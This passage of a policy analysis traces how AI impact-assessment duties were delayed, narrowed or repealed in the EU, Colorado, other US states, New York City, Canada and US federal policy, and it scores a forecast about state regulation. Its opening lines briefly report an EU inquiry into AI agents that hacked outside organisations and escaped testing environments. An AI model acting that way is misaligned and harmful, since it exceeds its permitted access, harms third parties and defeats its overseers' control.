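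By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. A request for information does not mean a fine will soon follow, as the GDPR's early years showed. Still, a forecaster who treated the AI Act as a single case would have had to classify it as both postponed and enforced in the same month.

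### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is its closest equivalent to NEPA's impact statement and the GDPR's data protection assessment. The Commission left it out of its 2021 proposal. Parliament added it in 2023 for nearly all users of high-risk systems, and the final negotiations narrowed it to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It applies only to stand-alone systems, except those that run critical infrastructure.

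Before first using such a system, the organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will supervise the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how those affected can complain. It then reports the results to the national authority.

The 2026 law did three things to this duty:

1. It moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, along with the other duties on stand-alone systems.
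2. It let organisations refer to their data protection assessment, or copy relevant parts of it, where that already covers the same ground. The 2024 text had said only that the new assessment should complement the older one.
3. It told the AI Office to allow for such references in the template questionnaire that the 2024 Act had already ordered it to write.

The list of organisations covered and the required contents of the assessment did not change, so the duty has been postponed but not yet weakened. The permission to copy from a data protection assessment could still weaken it. That assessment concentrates on personal data, and a hurried official may paste it in without asking whether, for example, a benefits system treats disabled applicants fairly.

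The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment was also weak from the start, because it is not on the Act's list of duties whose breach carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Any penalty for skipping the assessment therefore depends on national law. The 2026 amendments added a different duty to the list but not this one.

### The other simplification packages

The AI changes are part of a programme that began in February 2025, in which the Commission bundles amendments to several laws into one proposal, called an omnibus. By the end of that year it had proposed ten, on subjects from farming to defence. The programme also includes the chemicals omnibus and the changes to the GDPR.

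The first omnibus is the most useful comparison, because it also dealt with duties to assess and report harm. It targeted two directives. A 2022 directive required about 50,000 companies to report on their environmental and social effects. A 2024 due diligence directive required large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains and act on what they found.

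On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed both to postpone these duties and to shrink them. Parliament and the member states passed the postponement in under seven weeks. In December they agreed on the cuts, which became law early in 2026:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability reporting | Most companies with more than 250 employees | More than 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover |
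| Supply-chain due diligence | More than 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion turnover |
| First due diligence duties | July 2027 | July 2029 |

The cuts also removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan and the EU-wide rules on when victims could sue. The EU made these cuts before any company had to comply with the due diligence directive.

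The EU's law against importing goods from deforested land was due to apply at the end of 2024. The EU postponed it by a year and then, shortly before the new date, by another year, while easing some duties.

### Delay or rollback

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the AI changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and wanted deeper reform. In her view, the delay solves nothing because the standards may still be missing in December 2027 and too few notified bodies are qualified to test products under several laws at once. Her assessment is good evidence that the main duties are intact, since a critic of the Act has no reason to understate how far the EU loosened it. The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* similarly found that the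 Commission's original proposal left the substantive obligations unaltered.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis with Amnesty International and seven other groups, calls the same law a rollback. The groups' most serious objection is that reopening a law before it applies sets a precedent for companies that lost the first negotiation to use the preparation period to negotiate again. Bieker and Nolan (2026), in *European AI FOMO*, likewise see the Commission turning away from its ambition to set global rules because it fears missing the AI boom.

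On the text alone, Raposo has the better case for stand-alone systems, whose requirements are almost unchanged. The groups' case is stronger for machinery. The sustainability laws support their warning about what comes next, because large cuts followed the postponement of those laws within eight months. But the Commission had proposed those cuts on the same day as the delay, which was meant to allow time for them. The AI proposal came with no such plan for stand-alone systems. The deforestation law suggests that a second delay is at least as plausible as a cut. All these cases involve the same Commission and Parliament, so they are weaker evidence than three independent examples would be.

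The delay may make the duties easier to cut. Chemical companies that had paid for their REACH dossiers later wanted the rules left alone. The law firm Cooley advises clients to keep preparing for the AI Act, but companies that wait will have no compliance spending to protect.

Several events before the new dates should show which way the law is going:

- **The digital fitness check, planned for the first quarter of 2027.** Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* describes it as a review of the combined effect of the EU's digital laws. A proposal to shorten the list of high-risk uses or drop the fundamental rights assessment would be strong evidence of a rollback.
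- **A proposal for a second delay.** The 2026 law took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another postponement by late March 2027 for it to take effect before 2 December. The sustainability delay passed much faster, so silence in April would lower the probability without settling the matter.
- **Standards and national authorities.** If both are ready by the autumn of 2027, the official reasons for the delay will have gone. A further delay at that point would be hard to explain as anything but a change of policy.
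- **The Commission's rules on overlapping duties, due by 2 August 2027.** They may limit the AI Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. Narrow, specific exemptions would fit the official account, while broad ones would empty the duties without touching the Act's main text. Parliament or the member states can block them within three months, or six if either asks for more time.
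- **Medical devices.** In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them out of the Act's direct reach, as the EU has since done with machinery. If that passes, Parliament's defeated plan to move every product law will have begun to succeed one sector at a time.

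## Colorado's AI Act and the state bills like it

The EU postponed its duties on high-risk AI systems but kept nearly all of them. Colorado, the first American state to enact similar duties, also postponed its own, then repealed them seven weeks before they were due to take effect. In early 2025, a well-informed critic of Colorado's law had expected that similar legislation would soon cover much of the country.

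### A forecast from privacy law

The critic was Dean Ball, who writes a newsletter on technology policy. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, Ball (2025) listed twelve states considering rules like Colorado's. He predicted that within a year or two AI would be "the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history", unless there was "some kind of major course correction".

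Ball based his argument on privacy law. He wrote that when a national privacy law failed, campaigners learned that state legislatures were the easier route, and a new profession emerged to write data protection assessments. When attention moved to AI, in his account, largely the same academics, legislators, lobbyists and consultants planned to repeat the sequence, with the EU passing a broad AI law and American states following with narrower ones.

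Ball's best evidence was the wording of the bills. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare for a later assessment. Virginia's bill had the same four exemptions in almost the same words. Ball also pointed to a working group of state legislators run by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that large technology companies help fund. Nearly every legislator on the group's steering committee had introduced one of these bills, though the Forum denied coordinating the bills.

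Shared wording shows where a bill came from, but bills with a common origin can also fail together. Ball's essay described a Colorado task force that had spent months looking for ways to simplify the state's law. In January 2025 the task force reported agreement only on minor changes, and its members still disagreed about how much an AI system must contribute to a decision before the law applied. Ball concluded that other states should hold back, but he could also have concluded that Colorado's law might not last.

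### What the 2024 law required

Colorado's law aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which occurs when an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. The law covered accidental effects as well as deliberate ones. A system counted as high-risk if it was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", such as whether someone got a job, a home, a loan, insurance or medical care.

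The official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), separates developers, which make these systems, from deployers, which use them. An employer that bought software to screen job applications would have been a deployer, with three main duties:

- **Reasonable care.** The employer had to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.
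- **A risk management programme.** It needed a written policy and a continuing process for finding and reducing those risks.
- **An impact assessment.** At least once a year, and after any major change to the software, it had to record what the system was for, what data it used, whether it might discriminate and what the company had done about that.

The software's developer also had to use reasonable care and give the employer the information needed for the assessment. Either company had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the system had discriminated. Rejected applicants could correct wrong data about themselves and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human.

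A company that did all this gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care, although the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. The attorney general could ask for a copy of the company's assessment but applicants could not, and only the attorney general could enforce the law. NEPA's impact statements grew because outsiders could read them and sue, which outsiders could not have done with Colorado's assessments.

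### From signature to repeal

The legislature passed the bill on 8 May 2024, the last day of its session, by 41 votes to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis signed it nine days later but criticised its "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to simplify it before it took effect on 1 February 2026.

Colorado legislators tried twice in 2025 to change the law. In late April Senator Robert Rodriguez, its main sponsor, introduced a bill to soften it, but about a week later he asked a committee to drop the bill. In August Governor Polis called a special session, partly to reconsider the law. Talks on a replacement broke down over how far developers should be liable when a customer's use of their software led to discrimination. Legislators settled for postponing the law's start to 30 June 2026.

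Governor Polis was never a firm supporter of the law. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a statement from the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), says that he publicly backed Republican efforts in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Federal pressure on the state then grew in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that targeted Colorado's law as "excessive State regulation", according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026).

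On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Its main argument was that Colorado was violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing developers to build the state's preferred views into their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI made six constitutional claims and described developing an AI model as an "expressive act".

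Two weeks later the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side. It had never before intervened against a state's AI regulations, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

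No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. On the day the federal government moved to intervene, all three parties, including Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, asked the court to pause the case. They told the court, in a motion quoted by StateScoop, that the legislature might soon amend or replace the law and that Weiser did not intend to enforce it, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules. A magistrate judge approved a revised version of the request on 27 April.

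The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, reached the Senate four days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that it passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and that Polis signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez sponsored this bill too. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the original law, and the legislature had tried twice to make them before xAI sued.

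Colorado's assessment duty went through two of the five outcomes for such duties without ever applying to anyone. It stalled in August 2025, and legislators rolled it back less than nine months later.

### What the new law keeps

The 2026 law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops all three main duties but keeps most of the rights of the people affected. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

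| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk management programme | Required | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Required every year | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Developer's documentation for customers | Required, including what they need for an assessment | Required, covering uses, training data, limits and instructions |
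| Telling people about the system beforehand | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Human review of a bad decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

If an automated system contributes to a rejection or noticeably worse terms, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. The person affected can then ask for a review by a trained person who has the power to change the decision and does not simply accept the system's output.

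Enforcement will probably be light at first. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the department would need the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees.

Attorney General Weiser must adopt rules on the explanations, corrections and human reviews by 1 January 2027. His office published a draft on 11 August 2026 and set a hearing for 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). Byte Back (2026) reports that the draft would set detailed standards for when a system "materially influences" a decision and would extend duties to companies in the middle of the supply chain.

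Business groups asked for more time to comply. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office had kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that this statement would not bind the office later. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

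The April court order gives companies firmer protection than Weiser's statement does. U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, and therefore the 2026 law. It works as follows:

1. After Weiser adopts the final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would block the law while the case continues.
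2. The judge then decides on that request, with no deadline.
3. Weiser may not punish or even investigate any violation that happens before the fifteenth day after the decision.

If Weiser adopts the rules on 1 January, xAI can wait until 29 January to file, and a ruling could take months more. Only Weiser can enforce these duties, so for at least its first few weeks the law will be in force with no penalty for breaking it. The case was still pending in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). EPIC suggests that xAI may have little left to sue over, since the repeal removed many of the provisions it attacked.

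### Liability without an assessment

EPIC regards the new law as a serious loss. In its statement, EPIC lists the protections legislators removed and adds that many of the organisations most likely to use automated decisions are exempt from what remains.

The law firm Goodwin disagrees. Its *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* describes the new law as "far from gutting" the old protections, mainly because of its liability rules. If an automated decision breaks Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, a court will divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to fault. A contract that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination is void. In Goodwin's view, each company will therefore want evidence that it was careful, and the obvious way to get it is to test the system and set up the internal checks that the 2024 law required.

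Goodwin also thinks the new law reaches further. The old law applied when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision, while the new one applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. The new law also removes a broad exemption for banks. But its text supports EPIC's view on other sectors. Most health care organisations are exempt from the main duties except as employers, and insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.

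The liability argument depends on people suing. A rejected applicant has to learn that software was involved, suspect discrimination and then prove it, which usually requires data on how the system treated other people. The new explanations help applicants learn about the software, but don't help them much in proving discrimination. Under the 2024 law, the attorney general could have asked the employer for its assessment, but now there may be no assessment to ask for. Some companies may avoid testing because a test that finds a problem could become evidence against them.

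Goodwin is probably right about large employers and software vendors, which have the most to lose in court and have lawyers to warn them of the risk. The law no longer requires anyone to assess a system's risks, as EPIC says, although Goodwin notes that Colorado's general privacy law may still require an assessment in some cases. The attorney general's reports, due each year starting in January 2028, will count enforcement actions and warnings, so they won't show whether companies test their systems voluntarily.

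### The twelve states

Colorado had already enacted its law when Ball wrote, so it was not one of the twelve. The table shows what happened to the bills and rules Ball listed. For bills that made no progress, it gives their status at the end of 2025.

| State | What happened | Assessment duty on companies |
|---|---|---|
| California | Privacy agency's rules took effect in January 2026; the Senate put off a separate bill in September 2025 | Enacted, in a narrower form |
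| Connecticut | Senate passed a bill in May 2025 but the House never voted on it; a different AI law followed in 2026 | Stalled |
| Illinois | No floor vote | Stalled |
| Iowa | Not enacted | Stalled |
| Maryland | Died in committee | Stalled |
| Massachusetts | Not enacted | Stalled |
| Nebraska | Committee hearing but no floor vote | Stalled |
| New Mexico | Died when the 2025 session ended | Stalled |
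| New York | Not enacted | Stalled |
| Oklahoma | Not enacted | Stalled |
| Texas | Legislature passed a rewritten bill, signed in June 2025 | Removed before passage |
| Virginia | Legislature passed the bill; the governor vetoed it in March 2025 | Vetoed |

Virginia came closest to copying Colorado. Its legislature passed the bill a week after Ball's essay appeared, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, saying it would hold back the industry and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination.

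The original Texas bill would have required companies to carry out impact assessments and banned several uses of AI, many of them taken from Europe's list. Its sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, replaced it in March 2025 with a much lighter version. The final law, in force since January 2026, forbids companies from developing or using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A difference in how a system treats two groups is not enough to prove intent, so companies have much less reason to look for accidental discrimination.

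Connecticut's Senate passed bills of this kind in 2024 and 2025, but the House dropped both after Governor Ned Lamont opposed them. The state then enacted a different law, the CART Act. Mills reports that the act's first duties began on 1 October 2026, and that employers announcing mass layoffs must now disclose whether AI played a part.

Illinois had chosen another approach before Ball wrote. A 2024 amendment to its Human Rights Act bans employers from using AI in ways that result in unlawful discrimination, but doesn't require them to assess their systems first.

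Governors from both parties obstructed these bills. Youngkin is a Republican, and Lamont and Polis are Democrats. A forecaster who looked only at which party controlled each legislature would have missed much of the opposition.

California avoided the problem because its duty did not need a new vote or a governor's signature. In 2020 its voters approved a ballot measure that created a privacy agency and required it to write rules on risk assessments and automated decisions. The measure also limits the legislature's power to weaken the privacy law. The agency narrowed its draft in 2025 after objections from business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom. Its board still adopted the rules that July, and the state office that reviews regulations approved them in September.

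Under those rules, a business must assess certain risky uses of personal data before it starts them, weighing the benefits against the harm to people's privacy. These uses include making important decisions about people with automated technology. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses they had already begun, and must send the agency summary information from April 2028. The agency can also demand the full reports.

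The separate rules on notices and opt-outs for automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's definition is much narrower. It covers a system only if the system makes an important decision without real human involvement, meaning a person who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. A company could avoid the rules by adding such a person, though it might still have to do a risk assessment for another reason, such as using sensitive data. The rules also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, one of which is about $28 million in yearly revenue.

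Several legislatures could carry their 2025 bills over into 2026. But in a May 2026 review, Goodwin named California's rules as the most notable addition since Colorado's law and described a general move from comprehensive laws to narrower ones aimed at specific harms. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) also places Colorado among several states that have scaled back their early AI laws.

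### Scoring the forecast

Ball's prediction has a date but no probability, and there is no agreed measure of how heavily a technology is regulated. We therefore need a narrower test to score it, such as how many of the twelve states would require private companies to assess the AI systems they use for important decisions about people. The table counts one, and although Ball's longer deadline runs to February 2027, two late additions would still bring the total only to three.

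If a reader persuaded by the essay had given each state an 80% chance, their average Brier score would have been 1.18 with one success in twelve, where lower is better. Giving every state 50% would have scored 0.50, and 10% would have scored 0.15. The exact figures matter little because the twelve results are not independent. The bills shared a template, faced the same industry opposition and came up for debate in the same few months.

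Ball could object that his forecast was conditional, and that Youngkin's veto, the rewriting in Texas and the federal executive order might together amount to the "major course correction" he allowed for. That defence is reasonable up to a point, since he wrote the essay as a warning. He also joined the White House as an AI policy adviser two months later, so he had some chance to bring about the correction himself. But if any series of defeats for the bills counts as a correction, no result could have shown the forecast to be wrong.

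Ball has a better case on the broad wording. Goodwin writes that federal pressure has not slowed state lawmaking on AI, and lists new laws on chatbots, AI therapy and the use of AI in health care. Colorado itself passed a chatbot safety law in the same session in which it dropped its impact assessments. New York and California also passed laws on the most capable models. But the assessment duty, which Ball expected to impose much of the cost, did not spread, though he might look nearly right on a count of statutes alone.

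The privacy precedent supported a better forecast than the one Ball drew from it. No other state followed California's privacy law for almost three years, and most of the later state privacy laws came just before Ball was writing. Colorado's AI law was only nine months old at the time, and it would still be less than three years old when his two-year forecast ended. Comparing the two laws at the same age would have suggested at most one imitator by early 2027. It would also have wrongly suggested that Colorado's law would survive, as California's did.

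## AI assessment duties that lapsed or were barely followed

Colorado repealed its assessment duty before any company had to comply. A related duty for hiring software has been in force in New York City since July 2023, but few employers appear to follow it. The US Congress and the Canadian Parliament never passed their own bills. A presidential order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, although some of the rules made under it survive in altered form.

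### New York City's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which delayed the start twice. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* gives 5 July 2023 as the date its rules took effect.

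The audit only compares how often the tool selects applicants from each sex and racial group. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under older discrimination laws.

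The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DCWP's rules reduce this to three situations:

1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other factor.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a human decision.

Suppose two employers buy the same software for ranking applicants. The first needs an audit because it interviews whoever ranks highest, while the second doesn't because it tells its recruiters to give the ranking the same weight as work experience. The second employer doesn't have to report or justify this to anyone, and a rejected applicant can't check it.

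For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

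The 95% of employers for which no audit was found did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was required to have one. They emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, so the law changed at least one company's behaviour without producing an audit.

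Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case supported by the company's own audit could cost far more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market fail that rule and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than audits as a whole.

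A longer search found more audits but reached a similar conclusion. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. It found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some of that software may only store applications, so the gap may overstate the number of missing audits. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Most reported ratios that passed the four-fifths rule, but many of the tools could fail it, depending on how the applicants with missing data had fared.

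### Enforcement in New York

The city relied on complaints to find violations, but almost nobody complained. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that DCWP had received no complaints in the law's first fourteen months. Applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, and those who suspected it had trouble reaching the right office. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, staff misrouted 75% of the calls.

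In December 2025, auditors for the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement system for New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. This is the best available evidence of non-compliance because both reviews covered the same companies, though no formal proceeding has confirmed the 17 cases.

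DCWP had not wanted to enforce the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new money for enforcement. She described its approach as "education-first".

The agency has since changed more than the law has. It accepted most of the auditors' recommendations, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to lead it. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), Levine told the council in May that DCWP could now employ up to 561 people, the most in its history. He listed many recent cases, including ones involving delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a used-car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. WilmerHale nevertheless expected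 tougher enforcement, so in November its *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

Council members have not changed the definition. A bill filed in May 2026 would create an AI office within DCWP to handle complaints and recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Another measure, the New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and keeps the existing definition. More inspectors could catch employers that post a defective audit or none, but they will find it hard to prove that an employer gave a score more weight than it admits.

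Local Law 144's duty to audit has little practical effect, at least for now. It resembles REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, in that an employer without an audit may not use the tool. But REACH applies above a set tonnage, which an inspector can check, while whether Local Law 144 applies depends on how much a recruiter relies on a score. A forecaster therefore needs to know who decides whether a duty applies, as well as what happens if nobody acts. The EU's AI Act gives companies similar discretion over some systems, but it requires records that a regulator can use to start an inquiry.

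### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Members of Congress proposed a broader duty two years before New York City passed its law. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would direct the FTC to make large companies assess the automated systems they use or sell for important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. According to Congress.wiki's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would also require companies to send the FTC summary reports, create a public repository, and leave state laws in force.

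Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, have sponsored versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025. None has received a committee vote. The latest Senate version has eight sponsors, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists 31 for the House version, all Democrats. Most bills in Congress never become law, and a bill with no sponsors from the other party is even less likely to pass.

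Party control doesn't fully explain the failure, since the bill also stalled in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats held both chambers. A similar duty got further in the federal privacy bill that a House committee approved in July 2022, which would have required large data companies to assess their algorithms for harm. Republicans on that committee accepted the duty in return for things they wanted, including limits on state privacy laws. The stand-alone bill has nothing comparable for them, since it expressly leaves state laws alone.

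The 2025 version will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers again, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but President Trump could veto it. The duty is most likely to enter federal law through a larger privacy or AI bill, where it could be one term of a bargain. The four failed versions are repeated attempts at one proposal by the same two sponsors, so they shouldn't count as four separate cases in a reference class.

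### Canada's bill and its directive

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as Attard-Frost (2025) recounts in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, monitor their safeguards and publish a plain description of each system. The original bill left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations. In late 2023 the minister proposed defining it with a list of seven areas, including hiring and health care, so the committee had to study a bill that the government was still rewriting.

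The government had also combined the AI rules with a long-delayed reform of privacy law in one bill, C-27. It had no majority in the House of Commons, and the bill spent about 20 months in committee. The Wire Report's *Four cyber bills dead as parliament prorogued* (2025) reports that partisan wrangling stalled the committee's work.

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who was resigning as party leader, had Parliament prorogued, ending its session. Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025) explains that every pending bill then dies and must start again, with three readings in each chamber. The committee was still reviewing C-27 clause by clause, according to Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform*. Trudeau's resignation had nothing to do with AI, and the bill died only because it was so late. An earlier privacy bill had died the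 same way when the government called an election in 2021.

Canada's federal government already had an assessment duty for its own systems. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages the public service, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 without needing a vote in Parliament. A department planning to use software to make or help make decisions about people must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which works as follows:

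1. Officials answer questions about the decision, the people it affects, the data and the software, and each answer earns risk points.
2. They answer a second set of questions about safeguards. If the safeguards score at least 80% of the available points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score.
3. The result puts the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels require more, such as review by outside experts and a human making the final decision.
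4. The department publishes the assessment before it starts using the system.

The directive is still in force, although the bill lapsed. The Treasury Board tightened the directive in 2023 by extending it to systems used inside government, such as those for hiring civil servants.

Compliance is harder to judge. In April 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of about 300 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tested. At the time, the government's website listed only about 20 assessments, several of them from the immigration department, which uses software to sort visa applications. Many tools on the register didn't need an assessment, because they predated the directive or had no part in decisions about people. So, as with the New York counts, nobody outside the government knows how many assessments it was required to do. Redden's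 figures do show that a department can run a system for years without the public being able to tell whether it skipped a required assessment.

### The 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It required developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, to report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department. It also required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, to write rules on how agencies use AI.

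President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office, which rolled back the reporting duty on developers. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule for those reports in September 2024 but had not finished it.

The rules for agencies stayed in force after Trump revoked Biden's order because OMB had issued them in a separate memorandum in March 2024. Three days after the revocation, Trump told OMB to revise that memorandum, and OMB published a replacement on 3 April 2025. Both versions apply to AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety.

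| | March 2024 memorandum | April 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the AI covered | "Safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Impact assessment before use | Purpose, expected benefits, risks and data quality | Kept, with a cost analysis and a signed acceptance of the risk added |
| Testing before use | Required | Kept |
| Independent review | A separate requirement | Kept as part of the assessment |
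| Monitoring and staff training | Required | Kept |
| Unequal effects on different groups | Agencies must look for them and reduce them | No separate duty, but the assessment covers civil rights |
| Telling people about a decision against them | Required | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Required | Kept |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable | Dropped |
| Waivers | The agency's chief AI officer may grant them | Kept |
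| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| If the agency doesn't comply | It must stop using the AI | Kept |

The 2025 memorandum also exempts small, time-limited pilot projects under certain conditions. Its main cuts remove people's rights to be told about a decision that affects them and to opt out. Colorado's legislators did the reverse a year later, dropping companies' assessments but keeping notices and human review. Legislators and officials can evidently cut assessments and individual protections separately, so a forecast that "the AI law will survive" needs to specify which of these it covers.

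The assessment survived partly because it rested on more than Biden's order. Laws from 2020 and 2022 required OMB to give agencies guidance on AI and required agencies to list how they use it. Trump had also ordered such lists in December 2020. Deleting the memorandum would have left OMB with a legal duty to write another, and the existing text was an easy starting point.

The 2024 requirements had applied for only four months when OMB replaced them with the new memorandum, which moved the deadline back by 16 months. Agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses of AI at the end of 2024 and classed over 200 of them as affecting rights or safety, but OMB had let agencies delay compliance by up to a year for many of these. In terms of the five outcomes, the core assessment duty has held on paper, though postponed, while OMB has rolled back some of the protections around it.

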